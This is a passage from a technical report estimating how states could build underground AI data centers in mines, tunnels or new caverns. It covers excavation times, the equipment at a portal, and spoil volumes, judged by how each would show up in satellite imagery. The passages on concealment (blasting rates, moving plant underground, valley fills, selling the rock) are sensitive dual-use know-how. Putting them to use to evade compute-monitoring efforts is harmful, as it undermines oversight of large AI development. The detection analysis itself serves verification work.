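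Tencent revealed the project to the public on April 1, 2018, presenting it as an AI-run goose farm. China Central Television later showed the hill during construction, with the five entrances all on one side. DCD describes the entrances but mentions no spoil heap. The broadcast also showed a nearby hill where Huawei planned a similar data center, with no visible signs of construction yet. Xinhua's aerial photo dates from May 2023, almost three years after completion. By then Tencent had restored the vegetation, and Xinhua writes that from a distance the data center looks no different from natural mountain caves. Roads and buildings elsewhere on the site would still attract attention from above.

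Digging took up only a small part of the construction period. Work began in September 2017 and ended in July 2020, and Guiyang's government says that crews excavated the tunnels within four months. They spent the remaining two and a half years on other work, including installing equipment in the tunnels that Vertiv had assembled in factories and delivered in container-sized modules. An analyst with only a few images a year could easily have missed the digging, but would probably have seen the cleared ground and new entrances.

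### Kobe, Intacture and Green Mountain

In October 2026 the Japanese developer Mitsui Fudosan, the construction company Kumagai Gumi and the data center firm Getworks announced a data center in a tunnel under Kobe. A conveyor belt carried soil through the tunnel for land reclamation until September 2005, according to クラウド Watch's *三井不動産、既存トンネルを活用した地中型データセンターを開発* (2026). The partners will line up containers of servers inside the tunnel and plan to open the data center at the end of 2027, according to 神戸新聞's *神戸・須磨ベルコン跡、データセンターに* (2026).

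They intend to lease about 3 km of the tunnel, with 17,000 m² of floor some 40 meters underground, according to Вести.ru's *В Японии придумали, как использовать старые шахты и тоннели в ИИ-сфере*, which cites the newspaper Nikkei. That makes the tunnel less than 6 meters wide on average. The site will draw at most 20 MW, so it has at least 850 m² of floor per megawatt. Much of that floor is probably passageway, since technicians have to get past the containers. The long, thin shape would also be a poor fit for a single training cluster, because the cluster's network cables could not reach far enough.

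Intacture, near Trento in the Italian Alps, is smaller still. It is a 5 MW data center 100 meters below the surface in the San Romedio dolomite mine, where mining continues in other areas, according to *Data Centre in a Mine Located in The Alps* (Madgula, 2025). Companies were already storing cheese, wine and apples in the worked-out parts, which are dry and stay at 12°C. Green Mountain, a Norwegian data center company, took over a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger and, like Lefdal, cools its computers with fjord water.

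| Site | Space | Footprint, m² | Power, MW | m² per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, levels 1 to 3 | Olivine mine | 60,000 (estimate) | 200 | 300 |
| Gui'an, tunnels only | Mostly new tunnels | 15,000 to 30,000 | 20 (estimate) | 750 to 1,500 |
| Kobe | Conveyor tunnel | 17,000 | 20 | 850 |

Gui'an and Kobe both have more floor per megawatt than the volume formula's high case of 600 m². This doesn't contradict the working value for a purpose-built AI cluster, because Tencent installed ordinary servers and the Kobe partners have to use the tunnel they were offered. Lefdal, the only one of the three built around dense racks, has close to 300 m² per megawatt. One site is weak evidence, particularly when half of its advertised capacity is still planned.

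### Much smaller than the largest surface clusters

Lefdal's customers use about 8% as much power as New Carlisle in Indiana, the largest surface cluster. Even with all three phases complete, Lefdal would have less than 40% of New Carlisle's power. The tunnels at Gui'an and Kobe would each have about 2%, and Intacture less than 1%.

Rock does not seem to limit the size of underground data centers. Andersson told Capacity that power supply limits Lefdal's growth more than space does. Companies that want a gigawatt can usually buy flat land near a large power plant, so they have had little reason to look for a mountain there. The strikes on Amazon's data centers have now given the Emirati government such a reason. The small size of today's sites is therefore weak evidence that a state could not build a larger one.

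### What reuse does to the method

Of the sites described so far, only Gui'an involved digging large new halls for computers. Lefdal, Kobe, Intacture, Green Mountain, Iron Mountain's limestone mine in Pennsylvania and Bahnhof's bunker in Stockholm all occupy space dug for other purposes. The obvious explanation is cost. Andersson says that building in the mine costs 40 to 50% as much as building above ground. But he sells space there, and if every old mine offered such savings, many more of them would presumably contain data centers.

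A conversion still produces some rock. Taking half a meter off the entire 45,000 m² floor of the 150 MW case would produce 22,500 m³, or 4% of the 585,000 m³ from a new excavation. An analyst who applied the working values to that volume would conclude the site could hold about 6 MW.

The mine's own records are a better guide than its old spoil heap, which may be decades old and, at a mine like Lefdal, lacks much of the rock because it left as a product. Ordinary rock weighs about 2.7 tonnes per cubic meter, so every million tonnes removed leaves a hole of about 370,000 m³, enough for about 95 MW under the working values. That figure is an upper limit, because parts of any mine will be too narrow, steep or unstable to use, and miners may have refilled others with waste.

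### How many mines would be suitable

Many existing mines are large enough by volume to hold a data center. A 150 MW cluster needs a mine that has produced about 1.6 million tonnes of rock, and a 1,000 MW cluster needs one that has produced about 10.5 million. A mine producing a million tonnes a year would reach the first total in under two years and the second in just over ten. Floor area is a stricter test. At 300 m² per megawatt, a 10 MW cluster would fit in two average chambers of the Lefdal mine and a 150 MW cluster in 28, but a 1,000 MW cluster would need 188, two and a half times as many as the mine has. Some mines are larger, such as SubTropolis, a limestone mine under Kansas City where warehouses and other businesses rent more than 500,000 m².

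Many of the remaining mines are the wrong shape for a data center. Limestone, salt and dolomite often lie in thick, flat beds, and mining them leaves wide halls with level floors that trucks can drive into. Metal ores often run in steep, narrow veins, and mining them leaves tall slots reached by a shaft. A builder could bring servers down the shaft but would have to dig new halls at the bottom.

Water is a fairly manageable problem underground. Intacture's dolomite is completely dry, but conditions at Callio Lab, a research site in a deep Finnish mine, are probably more typical. Humidity there ranges from 50 to 100% depending on the level, and the tunnels need rock bolts, iron netting and sprayed concrete, according to Callio Lab's *Environment and conditions*. Sealed containers or separate buildings can keep servers dry. Part of Lefdal is 60 meters below sea level, beside a fjord, and the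 Kobe partners intend to recirculate groundwater for cooling, according to 吳 (2026), in *三井不動產首建地中數據中心 活用神戶隧道支援AI*. Pumping matters more than humidity, because a mine that would flood within weeks of a power failure is a poor site for chips worth billions of dollars.

A country with a long mining history therefore probably has many sites for a 10 MW cluster, some for 150 MW, and few or none for 1,000 MW. Tunnels provide more sites. According to Вести.ru, up to a third of Japan's tunnels are more than 50 years old, and many of those are often unused. Mitsui Fudosan wants to repeat the Kobe project elsewhere in Japan, and some Russian experts have proposed using mines in the Urals and the Murmansk region.

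Old mines have a disadvantage as hiding places, because they appear on maps and in company archives, and former miners know their layout. An intelligence service could list a country's large, accessible mines and check each one for new activity every few months, which is far easier than searching every hillside for a new tunnel. A builder who expected these checks might dig at a new site instead, despite the spoil that would produce.

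### Traces of a conversion

Renewed traffic at a closed mine is the simplest sign. Lefdal normally has three data halls under construction at once, and a new customer moves in about 12 months after signing a contract. All materials arrive through the mine's single entrance. Lefdal, Gui'an and Kobe all use container-sized modules, which are easy to recognize on a truck, although a covered loading area would hide what the trucks carry into the mountain.

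The entrance may change too. Andersson expects that within a few years AI systems will arrive fully assembled on skids measuring 3 by 6 meters and weighing about 16 tonnes. Lefdal is already planning wider doors and stronger floors for them. Tencent fitted its entrances with large red blast gates. A widened portal or a resurfaced road at an abandoned mine would be worth a closer look, but a warehouse or a reopened mine needs the same changes.

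Heat and electricity use are harder to explain away, since even 10 MW is far more power than an underground cheese store needs.

Open conversions also leave documents. The City of Kobe published its call for ideas in August 2025, took companies through the tunnel that September, and then posted a summary of the proposals from six bidders, which included a plant factory and an information facility (神戸市's *ベルトコンベア跡トンネルの利活用に関するサウンディング型市場調査結果概要*). A secret project would skip these steps, but a government would still have to end the previous owner's lease, keep visitors out and explain to neighbors why the old mine is guarded.

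## How long the digging takes and what equipment it needs

Digging a new cavern for a 150 MW cluster would probably take between one and two and a half years, and machines, supplies and workers would occupy the ground outside the entrance for longer than that. The basic estimate is a division:

time = volume ÷ (faces × output per face)

Digging time depends on the volume of rock to remove, the number of faces (exposed walls of rock where crews dig) worked at once, and the output per face. The size of the cluster determines the volume, and the builder chooses the number of faces. The output per face has to come from engineering records, where it varies about threefold even among projects that went reasonably well.

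### One round of drill and blast

Drill and blast is the only cost-effective way to dig large caverns in hard rock, according to the Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Guide to Cavern Engineering* (2018), a Hong Kong government manual. The crew works in repeated cycles, called rounds, that each move the face forward by a few meters. A round 5 meters deep in a face of 100 m² removes 500 m³ of solid rock.

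The crew may first drill a few long holes to look for water and weak rock ahead, and pump in cement if they find too much of either. A drilling jumbo, a vehicle with two or three hydraulic drills on long arms, then bores the blast holes. These are about 5 centimeters wide and 4 to 6 meters deep, and a 100 m² face needs about 130 of them. Each drill can cut about 2 meters a minute, so a jumbo with three drills needs almost two hours of drilling, plus the time to move from hole to hole.

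Workers then pack the holes with explosive and set the detonators to fire in sequence over a few seconds. Holes near the middle fire first and open a cavity. The rock around them breaks toward that cavity. Lightly charged holes along the edge fire last to leave a fairly smooth wall.

Once fans have cleared the fumes, an excavator with a hydraulic hammer knocks loose pieces off the roof. Loaders and trucks then take away the broken rock, which now fills about 750 m³. This is often the slowest step. Finally, the crew secures the new stretch of roof with steel bolts (6 to 15 an hour) and sprayed concrete (about 25 m³ an hour). This work takes a few hours in good rock but can take longer than all the other steps combined if the rock is weak.

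A round therefore takes roughly half a day to a day. The Geotechnical Engineering Office puts the practical maximum at 70 meters a week, with two blasts a day, six days a week. Hong Kong contractors who faced few constraints averaged 21 to 38 meters a week over whole tunnels. Others averaged less than 5, in some cases because they could blast only every second day or had to wait for permits.

### Opening a hall from the top down

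A hall 20 meters wide and 11 meters high at the center has a cross-section of about 195 m². In theory a drilling jumbo can drill 200 m² from one position, but weak rock, vibration limits and the machines' reach often restrict the first cut to 100 or 120 m². The crew therefore digs the hall in at least two stages.

Crews begin with the top heading, the part just under the roof. From there they can reach the roof to bolt it and spray it with concrete, so the rock overhead is secured before anyone works below. In poor rock they drive a narrow heading first, study the rock it exposes, and then widen it.

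Crews remove the rest of the rock in horizontal slices called benches. A bench is open on top as well as in front, so the rock breaks easily and needs less drilling and explosive. Crews can also drill straight down, as in a quarry, while loaders work elsewhere in the hall. A hall 11 meters high needs only one bench, but a tall hall needs several. Trucks have to reach every level, so the builder may dig ramps and side tunnels that have no use once the hall is finished. In an engineering thesis, Khalili uses computer models to compare the top heading and bench sequence with two others: driving tunnels along the sides first, and enlarging a small opening outward.

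Crews followed the top-down sequence at Snowy 2.0, a hydropower project in southeastern Australia with a power station about 800 meters underground. They began excavating the two main halls in June 2023, according to ESD News' *Excavation breakthrough for Snowy 2.0 transformer hall*. The machine hall will be 251 meters long and 52 meters high, and the transformer hall 223 meters long and 46 meters high. In the transformer hall, crews drove a central heading from both ends, then widened it sideways. The heading took 77 blasts and produced about 17,000 m³, according to pv magazine Australia's *Breakthrough milestone for Snowy 2.0*. Each blast produced only about 220 m³ because the heading was narrow and each blast advanced it 3 or 4 meters.

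### Tunnel boring machines

A tunnel boring machine (TBM) presses a rotating steel head against the rock and cuts a round tunnel in one pass. It works continuously, and in good rock it can advance several hundred meters a month, faster than drill and blast. It suits long, straight tunnels. For tunnels shorter than about 3 or 4 kilometers, the time and cost of delivering and assembling the machine usually outweigh its speed.

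A tunnel boring machine is poorly suited to digging wide halls. The two machines for a motorway tunnel under Sydney Harbour have heads 15.7 meters in diameter, according to the NSW Government's *Last look before the bore*, which is still too small to cut a hall 20 meters wide. Each machine is 137 meters long, weighs more than 4,300 tonnes and was assembled in purpose-dug caverns, according to the NSW Government's *Preparing for launch*. A hall 225 meters long is less than twice the length of such a machine, and to dig ten parallel halls, the crew would have to turn the machine around or rebuild it for each one. They would also have to fill in the tunnel's curved floor before racks could stand on it.

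A TBM can also lose months when it meets bad ground. WattClarity's *A tale of two mega-projects* reports that Florence, one of Snowy 2.0's machines, stood still for about a year before resuming work in December 2023, then got stuck in hard rock the following May. Another Snowy 2.0 machine, Lady Eileen Hudson, finished a 2.85-kilometer access tunnel in October 2022 and a second tunnel, 6 kilometers long, in May 2026. It averaged about 140 meters a month on the second tunnel, including the time between the two drives, which is within the range of Hong Kong's better drill-and-blast tunnels.

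The delivery of a tunnel boring machine (TBM) is hard to miss. Trucks brought more than 140 large loads for Snowy 2.0's fourth machine from a port to the mountains within weeks, and over 1,500 people watched one convoy pass through the town of Cooma, according to Snowy Hydro's *Snowy 2.0*. The builder of a hidden data center might still want a TBM for a very long access tunnel, but would almost certainly excavate the halls by blasting.

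### Four large excavations

| | Cheyenne Mountain | Gjøvik hall | Jurong Rock Caverns | Snowy 2.0 caverns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Military command center | Ice hockey arena | Oil storage | Hydropower station |
| Rock dug, m³ | 170,000 to 233,000 | 140,000 | 2 to 3 million | 733,000 by February 2026 |
| Widest hall | 14 m | 61 m | 20 m | About 30 m |
| Main digging period | 15 months | 9 months | Up to 7 years | 32 months to that date |
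| Whole-site average, m³ per month | 11,000 to 16,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 to 36,000 | 23,000 |
| Workers | At least 200 | – | 1,700 | Over 5,000 on the whole project |

Digging at Cheyenne Mountain began in May 1961 and was nearly complete by August 1962. Crews used more than 500 tons of dynamite to remove over 6 million cubic feet (170,000 m³) of granite, according to CSPM's *NORAD*, a page from a Colorado Springs museum. SAH Archipedia, an architecture encyclopedia, gives 693,000 tons of rock, or about 233,000 m³. The larger figure may include overbreak or later work, such as the reservoirs another contractor dug inside the mountain.

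Engineers found cracks in the granite running parallel to the planned corridors and had to rotate the whole layout by 70 degrees. *Methods And Costs Of Constructing The Underground Facility* (Howes, 1966) describes one weak zone that needed an exceptionally thick lining of reinforced concrete. The excavation was not officially complete until May 1964, almost two years after most of the rock had been removed.

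The Gjøvik arena went much more smoothly. Multiconsult's *Gjøvik Olympic Hall* reports that blasting and roof support took nine months and the entire project two years. The arena is a useful comparison for a small cluster. Its volume of 140,000 m³ would be enough for 36 MW under the working values, but its floor of about 5,600 m² would hold only 19 MW, because an arena is far taller than a computer hall.

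The records for Jurong, under the seabed off Singapore, are harder to interpret. Amberg Engineering's *Jurong Rock Cavern* gives a total volume of about 3 million m³, including access tunnels. Wild Singapore News' *Hard work ahead at Jurong cavern* (2009) describes a first phase with 8 kilometers of tunnels and nine storage galleries, each 340 meters long, 20 meters wide and 27 meters high. The galleries account for about 1.5 million m³, so the tunnels would need an average cross-section of almost 190 m² to make up the rest, which seems too large. If Amberg's figure is for broken rock, the in-place volume was about 2 million m³.

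The dates also differ. Construction started in 2007 and employed about 1,700 workers, according to Wild Singapore News' *Singapore opens S$950m underground rock cavern at Jurong* (2014), but Sika's *Robust Shotcrete reinforcements for Jurong Rock Cavern* dates the first-phase works from the end of 2009. Two caverns were ready in March 2014, and the other three were due by the end of 2016. The table covers the period from the end of 2009 to the end of 2016. Crews spent part of that time installing pipes and pumps, so they must have dug faster than the average in their busiest months.

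Snowy 2.0 is the closest of the four in volume to the 150 MW case. By February 2026, crews had dug more than 733,000 m³ from its caverns by drill and blast, according to Region (2026). If they dug all of that from June 2023 onward, they averaged 23,000 m³ a month. In January 2024 the owner expected digging in the two halls to continue through that year. In October 2026 the power station complex was still only 90% excavated, according to Snowy Hydro. Delays of this size seem at least as likely in a secret project, which would have less choice of contractors and could not easily call in foreign specialists.

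### Output per face and the reference cases

Whole-site averages conceal how many faces each project worked. A few records allow a direct estimate for one face, and they bracket a starting assumption of 10,000 m³ per month:

| Record | m³ per face per month |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong tunnels with few constraints, 100 m² face | 9,000 to 16,000 |
| Snowy 2.0 caverns, if four faces were active on average | 6,000 |
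| One roadheader at Hunter Street station, Sydney | 5,000 |

A roadheader, a machine with a toothed cutting head on a movable arm, works well in soft or medium rock. At Hunter Street, one roadheader and 57 workers removed more than 240,000 tonnes in 20 months, according to the NSW Government's *Dig complete on Hunter Street metro station*. That is about 100,000 m³ of the local sandstone.

Benches can do considerably better than any of these. The Geotechnical Engineering Office gives 5,000 to 10,000 m³ a week for a single cavern, or 22,000 to 43,000 m³ a month. But that includes the easy quarrying stage and leaves out external delays, and a computer hall has only one low bench. A range of 5,000 to 15,000 m³ per face per month seems reasonable, with 10,000 in the middle. The reference cases then take this many months to dig:

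| Output per face per month | 10 MW, one face | 150 MW, four faces | 1,000 MW, ten faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m³ | 8 | 29 | 78 |
| 10,000 m³ | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| 15,000 m³ | 3 | 10 | 26 |

The volume to be excavated is just as uncertain. At the middle excavation rate, digging for a 150 MW data center would take 4 months with the low volume estimate and 40 months with the high one.

The middle row seems somewhat optimistic for the larger clusters when compared with whole projects. Four faces at 10,000 m³ a month each would excavate 40,000 m³ a month, more than any of the four projects averaged. At Snowy 2.0's rate, the 150 MW cavern would take about 25 months, so two years is probably a better estimate than 15 months.

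Finishing the 1,000 MW case in 39 months would require excavating 100,000 m³ a month. At Jurong's average rate, the excavation would take 9 to 14 years. The Geotechnical Engineering Office reports that large projects outside Hong Kong have reached 60,000 m³ a week. A builder who could sustain that rate would finish in 15 months. A government that treated a gigawatt cavern as a national priority might come close to the 39-month schedule, though it would be running one of the largest underground construction sites in the world.

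Quieter methods are much slower. Crews can split rock with hydraulic wedges instead of explosives, which causes little disturbance at the surface, but they usually advance by less than a meter a day in good rock. A 100 m² face would then yield at most 3,000 m³ a month, so excavating the 150 MW case from four faces would take at least four years. A site that blasted as rarely as Hong Kong's most constrained tunnels would take more than five and a half years.

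### Before and after the main dig

Before digging a hall, crews have to clear the portal, cut back the slope and secure it. This might take a month or two on easy ground, but steep terrain can require a large excavation. At Snowy 2.0's Talbingo water intake, crews removed 570,000 m³ in two years, nearly as much as the total excavated in the 150 MW case, and left a rock face 110 meters high, according to Global Trenchless News' *Snowy 2.0 marks tunnel excavation milestone*. An access tunnel for trucks needs a much smaller cut.

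A 500-meter access tunnel takes another three to six months at 21 to 38 meters a week, and a narrow tunnel will probably take closer to six. The volume formula already counts this rock, but a tunnel with a 25 m² face yields only 2,000 to 4,000 m³ a month, so the digging time depends more on the tunnel's length than on its volume. For a 10 MW cluster, the tunnel could take longer to dig than the halls.

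Installing the permanent lining, drainage, floors, power and cooling after the digging usually takes longer than removing the rock. At Gjøvik this work took about 15 of the 24 months. At Cheyenne Mountain, workers were installing the first of more than 1,300 giant springs under the buildings in about 1963, according to Brookings' *Construction of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) (Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado)*, and the center was not fully operational until February 1967. Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou took four months to dig and another two and a half years to fit out. Prefabricated modules can shorten this stage. A new customer at Lefdal moves in about 12 months after signing, but the chambers there already exist.

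The 10 MW case takes about 20 to 41 months in all, the 150 MW case 31 to 52, and the 1,000 MW case 55 to 76. These totals include four to seven months for the portal and tunnel and 12 to 30 months for lining and fitting out. They use the middle output and assume that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. A large site could fit out its first halls while crews dig the last ones, if it kept dust and blast vibration away from the computers.

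### More faces, less time

Doubling the number of faces from four to eight would cut the 150 MW dig from 15 months to between seven and eight. The crews would still have to remove the same amount of rock. At 500 m³ per round, the cavern takes 1,170 blasts, so they would fire about 160 a month instead of about 80. The site would need more drill rigs, loaders, fans, sprayed concrete and workers at any one time, and twice as much rock would leave through the portal each day.

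The gain from working more faces also shrinks at some point. Crews have only one face until the access tunnel reaches the halls, and they must dig a second tunnel or a passage along the ends of the halls before they can spread out. After that, the faces share the same road and fresh air. One jumbo can serve two faces by drilling at one while loaders clear the other, so doubling the faces doesn't require exactly double the equipment. The builder of a gigawatt site with ten faces would probably want at least two portals.

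An observer who gets one image a month would have about 15 chances to see the slower dig in progress and seven or eight to see the faster one. Each image of the faster dig would show more vehicles and a larger yard. A builder who expects only occasional sharp images may do better with a fast dig, though a slow one might attract less attention from people living nearby.

### What stands at the portal

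Image resolution is the width of ground that each pixel covers. A dump truck about 10 meters long and 3 meters wide fills three pixels at a resolution of 3 meters, enough for a speck. At 0.5 meters it is about 20 pixels long and 6 wide, so an analyst can recognize and count trucks. At 0.3 meters it is 33 by 10, and the shape of the body starts to help identify the type. The following judgments are estimates based on ordinary equipment sizes, for a clear image with nothing under a roof or trees:

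| Item and rough size | At 3 m | At 0.5 m | At 0.3 m | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill rigs, 15 × 3 m | No | A long vehicle | Drill arms, if extended | The dig, mostly underground |
| Loaders, 10 × 3 m | No | Yes | Yes, often with the bucket | The dig |
| Trucks, 10 × 3 m | Specks, or a row if parked together | Yes | Yes, often with the type | The dig, then fewer for deliveries |
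| Fans and air ducts, 2 to 3 m wide | Rarely | Large ducts | Fans and ducts | Early tunneling until permanent ventilation works |
| Concrete plant, 30 × 30 m | A bright patch | Silos and gravel bins | Conveyors and mixer trucks | The dig and the lining |
| Explosives store, 20 to 50 m with its fence | A clearing at most | Buildings and earth banks | Some fences and gates | First blast to last |
| Water treatment, ponds or tanks of 5 to 40 m | Large ponds only | Yes | Yes, with larger pipes | The dig and the lining, sometimes permanently |
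| Worker housing, up to several hectares | Yes, as a new built-up area | Separate cabins | Cabins, cars and paths | Often until fitting out ends |

No single item in the table distinguishes a data center from a road tunnel or a mine. A fan and duct at a portal are fairly good evidence of digging behind it, since a working storage tunnel would normally have permanent ventilation. A concrete plant could serve any building project nearby. The explosives store is more specific, because builders place it apart from other buildings and surround it with fences or earth banks. At Cheyenne Mountain's ratio of roughly 2 kilograms of explosives per cubic meter, the 150 MW case would need about 1,200 tonnes. Modern blasting in large faces can use about half as much. A site that receives a delivery for each day's blasts may not need a store.

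Treatment ponds appear early because drilling and washing down rock produce muddy water. Their size depends more on how wet the rock is than on the size of the cavern, so it is a poor guide to the data center's power capacity.

Large parts of the yard can also sit inside the mountain. The Geotechnical Engineering Office advises planners of big caverns to consider putting a rock-processing plant and a concrete plant underground, side by side, to spare the neighbors noise and traffic. A crusher near the face can feed a conveyor, which greatly reduces the number of trucks. The builder first has to dig space for all this, so machinery is most likely to be outside in the early months. CriticalPast describes archive footage of Cheyenne Mountain in which a concrete pump and a conveyor still stood outside the portal.

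People are harder to move inside. Digging 40,000 m³ a month would take about 450 workers if scaled up from Hunter Street, or 2,000 to 3,000 if scaled from Jurong, though Jurong's workforce also included people who were not digging. Far from a town, workers would need a camp, and one for 500 people could easily cover a hectare. Snowy Hydro's *Snowy 2.0 replacement draft AIP plan executive summary* (2025) lists camp accommodation and services as a separate category of work, alongside tunneling and roads. Smith's *Working on Cheyenne Mountain was a blast* reports that some workers there lived in tents on the site, even though it was on the edge of Colorado Springs. A builder could instead bus workers in from a town, but would then need a parking area and a steady stream of buses at every change of shift.

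## Where the excavated rock goes

Rock swells when it is blasted because the broken pieces have gaps between them, as Caterpillar's *Swell & Void Percentage, Load Factors* explains. With a swell factor of 1.5, excavating 100 m³ of solid rock produces 150 m³ of spoil, a third of which is air.

### How much rock swells

Entwisle, Lee and Lawley (2015), in *User guide for ‘BGS Civils’*, a British Geological Survey report, collected values from several engineering references:

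| Material | Swell factor when loose |
|---|---|
| Granite | 1.50 to 1.86 |
| Gneiss | 1.67 to 1.80 |
| Limestone | 1.63 to 1.80 |
| Sandstone | 1.39 to 1.80 |
| Chalk | 1.30 to 1.50 |
| Clay | 1.20 to 1.40 |
| Sand and gravel | 1.05 to 1.30 |

Strong rock breaks into blocks with large gaps between them, while clay squeezes together. The references differ even for a single rock type, partly because some blasts leave mostly boulders while others leave many small stones that fill the gaps.

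The working value of 1.5 is low for freshly blasted hard rock. AusIMM's *Bulking factors for expansion of common rock materials*, a table from an Australasian mining institute, gives 1.75 for granite, which goes from 2.72 tonnes per cubic meter in the ground to 1.55 in a loose pile. A heap then compacts as trucks and bulldozers drive over it, upper layers press down on lower ones, and rain washes fine grains into the gaps. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Production Estimations* (2014), a training manual, uses 1.5 for loose blasted rock and 1.3 after compaction.

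Careful compaction can reduce the volume of spoil further. At the Brenner Base Tunnel, a railway tunnel under construction between Austria and Italy, crews spread the spoil in layers 60 centimeters thick and roll each one. Orsi, Rapp and Burger (2016), in *Errichtung und Überwachung hoher Böschungen von Tunnelausbruchdeponien beim Bau des Brenner Basistunnels*, report densities of 2.0 to 2.7 tonnes per cubic meter. If the solid rock weighs 2.7 tonnes per cubic meter, the lower density means a swell factor of 1.35. The upper density would mean the fill had no gaps, so it can't be true of the whole fill.

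The Gotthard Base Tunnel, a 57-kilometer railway tunnel under the Swiss Alps, provides a check at a much larger scale. The trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling puts its spoil at 13.3 million m³ and about 25 million tonnes. That is 1.9 tonnes per cubic meter, which is too light for solid rock, so the volume must be for broken rock. If the rock weighed 2.7 tonnes per cubic meter in the ground, the swell factor is 1.44.

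An analyst who measures 880,000 m³ of spoil without knowing how tightly it is packed would estimate a cluster of about 130 MW using a swell factor of 1.75, or about 170 MW using 1.3. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about floor area.

### Spoil from the three clusters

| | 10 MW | 150 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place volume | 39,000 m³ | 585,000 m³ | 3.9 million m³ |
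| Spoil | 58,500 m³ | 877,500 m³ | 5.85 million m³ |
| Mass, at 2.7 tonnes per in-place m³ | 105,000 t | 1.58 million t | 10.5 million t |
| Area at a mean depth of 10 m | 0.6 ha | 8.8 ha | 58.5 ha |
| Truckloads of 15 m³ | 3,900 | 58,500 | 390,000 |
| Loads per working day | 38 | 150 | 385 |
| Years of output from an average US quarry | 0.25 | 3.7 | 25 |

A 15 m³ load weighs about 27 tonnes. The daily figures assume the middle digging times of 4, 15 and 39 months, with 26 working days a month.

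*Stone (Crushed)* (Willett, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, estimates that 3,500 American quarries produced 1.5 billion tonnes of crushed stone in 2025, or an average of about 430,000 tonnes each. A crew digging the 150 MW cavern in 15 months would produce rock about three times as fast as an average quarry. The 10 MW dig would produce rock more slowly than an average quarry, so its rate of output alone would hardly stand out in a region with any mining.

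The mean depth of 10 meters is realistic for a large fill. SBS's *Traditional owners concerned with plan to dump spoil in Kosciuszko National Park* (2021) reports a plan to place about 7 million m³ from Snowy 2.0 on 55 hectares, an average depth of 13 meters. But some builders spread spoil much more thinly. At the south portal of the Chiltern tunnel, on Britain's HS2 railway, 2.6 million m³ of chalk will go into landscaping a 127-hectare site, according to RailBusinessDaily. Spread evenly over the whole site, it would be 2 meters deep. At that depth, spoil from the 150 MW facility would cover 44 hectares, disturbing a much larger area but raising the ground much less.

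For the 10 MW case, 0.6 hectares is close to the smallest area the spoil could cover. A cone with that base and a mean depth of 10 meters would be 30 meters high, with sides at 35 degrees, about as steep as loose rock will stand. If the sides rose 1 meter for every 3 meters across, the same spoil would cover almost a hectare.

### Heaps and valley fills

Leaving the rock near the portal is usually the cheapest option. It keeps trucks off public roads, but satellites can photograph the whole volume. The heap may still be hard to interpret from a single image while digging continues, since the image shows only what is there that day. According to the spoil plan in Snowy Hydro's *Snowy 2.0 Main Works* (2025), temporary stockpiles at the portals, camps and roadways change in size and location as crews dig, test and reuse the rock.

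Under the plan, permanent fills should also look as natural as possible, with few straight edges and few slopes steeper than 18 degrees. Snowy Hydro has to do this because it is building in a national park. A builder trying to hide a data center could follow the same guidelines, and an analyst looking for a conical heap would miss the fill.

A side valley can hold far more rock than a flat yard. The Brenner tunnel's largest fill, in Austria's Padaster valley, has room for 7.7 million m³, more than the spoil from the 1,000 MW case. It has raised the valley floor by 70 to 80 meters and changed the valley's shape from a steep V to a broad U, according to Euronews' *What it takes to build the world’s longest railway tunnel* (2026). When four tunnel boring machines were running, the valley received more than 250,000 m³ of spoil each month. At that rate, the spoil from the 150 MW case would arrive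 in three and a half months.

Hardly any of the rock came by truck. A conveyor up to 30 kilometers long carried it from the tunnel faces, with the last stretch running through a 950-meter tunnel dug for this purpose, according to *The Brenner Base Tunnel*, a brochure from BBT SE, the company building the railway. Filling the valley still required other visible works. Before the first load arrived, crews had to divert the valley's stream into a 1,500-meter tunnel. They also built a barrier against boulders upstream and a large sediment basin where the stream comes back out. An analyst could notice these works before there was any heap to measure.

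### Crushing the rock for concrete and roads

Crushed rock can leave the site as an ordinary product. At the Gotthard, 22% of the excavated volume went back into the tunnel as aggregate, the sand and stones in concrete, according to Tunnels and Tunnelling. More than half left by train for other customers, who used it in building materials and embankments. Another 24% filled old pits, valley sites and part of a lake, and about 1% was contaminated and went to landfill. The *Sustainability fact sheet* (2015) says that builders recycled more than 90% of the rock, but that figure includes the rock used to fill the lake and the pits. The final total of excavated rock was more than 28 million tonnes, according to Swissinfo's *When a mountain becomes an island*.

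Reusing the rock took a lot of equipment. Contractors crushed it inside the tunnel into pieces no larger than 150 millimeters, and another contractor crushed and sorted it again outside. The chips from the boring machines were too angular for good concrete, so the railway company and a technical university in Zurich spent four years developing a machine to round them.

The supply of excavated rock also had to match demand. *Materialbewirtschaftung am Gotthard‐Basistunnel* (Lieb, 2009) reports that the project's planners had allowed generous margins but still had to alter their plans and facilities extensively because of changes in when and where rock came out.

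If the 150 MW data center reused 22% of its rock, more than 1.2 million tonnes would still be left. The share reused would probably be lower, because sprayed concrete and rock bolts use less aggregate than the thick lining of a railway tunnel. Selling the rest would shrink the heap, but would add crushers, screens, piles of stone sorted by size and outgoing deliveries. Nobody can trace the stone from an image once it lies under a road. But a remote region may not have enough construction to absorb the output of three average quarries, and competitors would notice an unexplained supply of cheap stone.

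### New land on the coast

The builders of the Channel Tunnel considered around 60 places for the spoil from the English side. They chose the foot of Shakespeare Cliff, near Dover, mainly because the rock would not have to travel to another site, according to Samphire Hoe's website. Rail wagons carried the chalk marl back along the tunnel, and a conveyor lifted it to the surface, where it filled lagoons behind a sea wall 1.7 kilometers long. Almost 5 million m³ of spoil made 45 hectares of new land, with an average depth of about 11 meters.

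After construction ended in 1993, workers finished landscaping the site and sowed 31 species of wildflower. It opened as a nature reserve in 1997, and the tunnel's cooling plant occupies a quarter of the new land. Land reclamation like this produces no road traffic or obvious heap, but it permanently moves the coastline, which anyone can see by comparing it with an old map or image.

London's Crossrail project, now the Elizabeth line, had to carry its spoil much farther. Landers (2022) reports that nearly half of the 7 million tonnes went to Wallasea Island, on the Essex coast, to create 165 hectares of wetland and other coastal habitat. *Excavated Materials Story* (Mellings and Limna, 2017) reports that shipping the spoil first required a new 180-meter jetty, an 800-meter conveyor on the island and two transfer yards along the Thames, one of which had room for a year's worth of spoil. The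 RSPB, the bird charity that runs the reserve, says about 20 dump trucks then moved the earth around the island.

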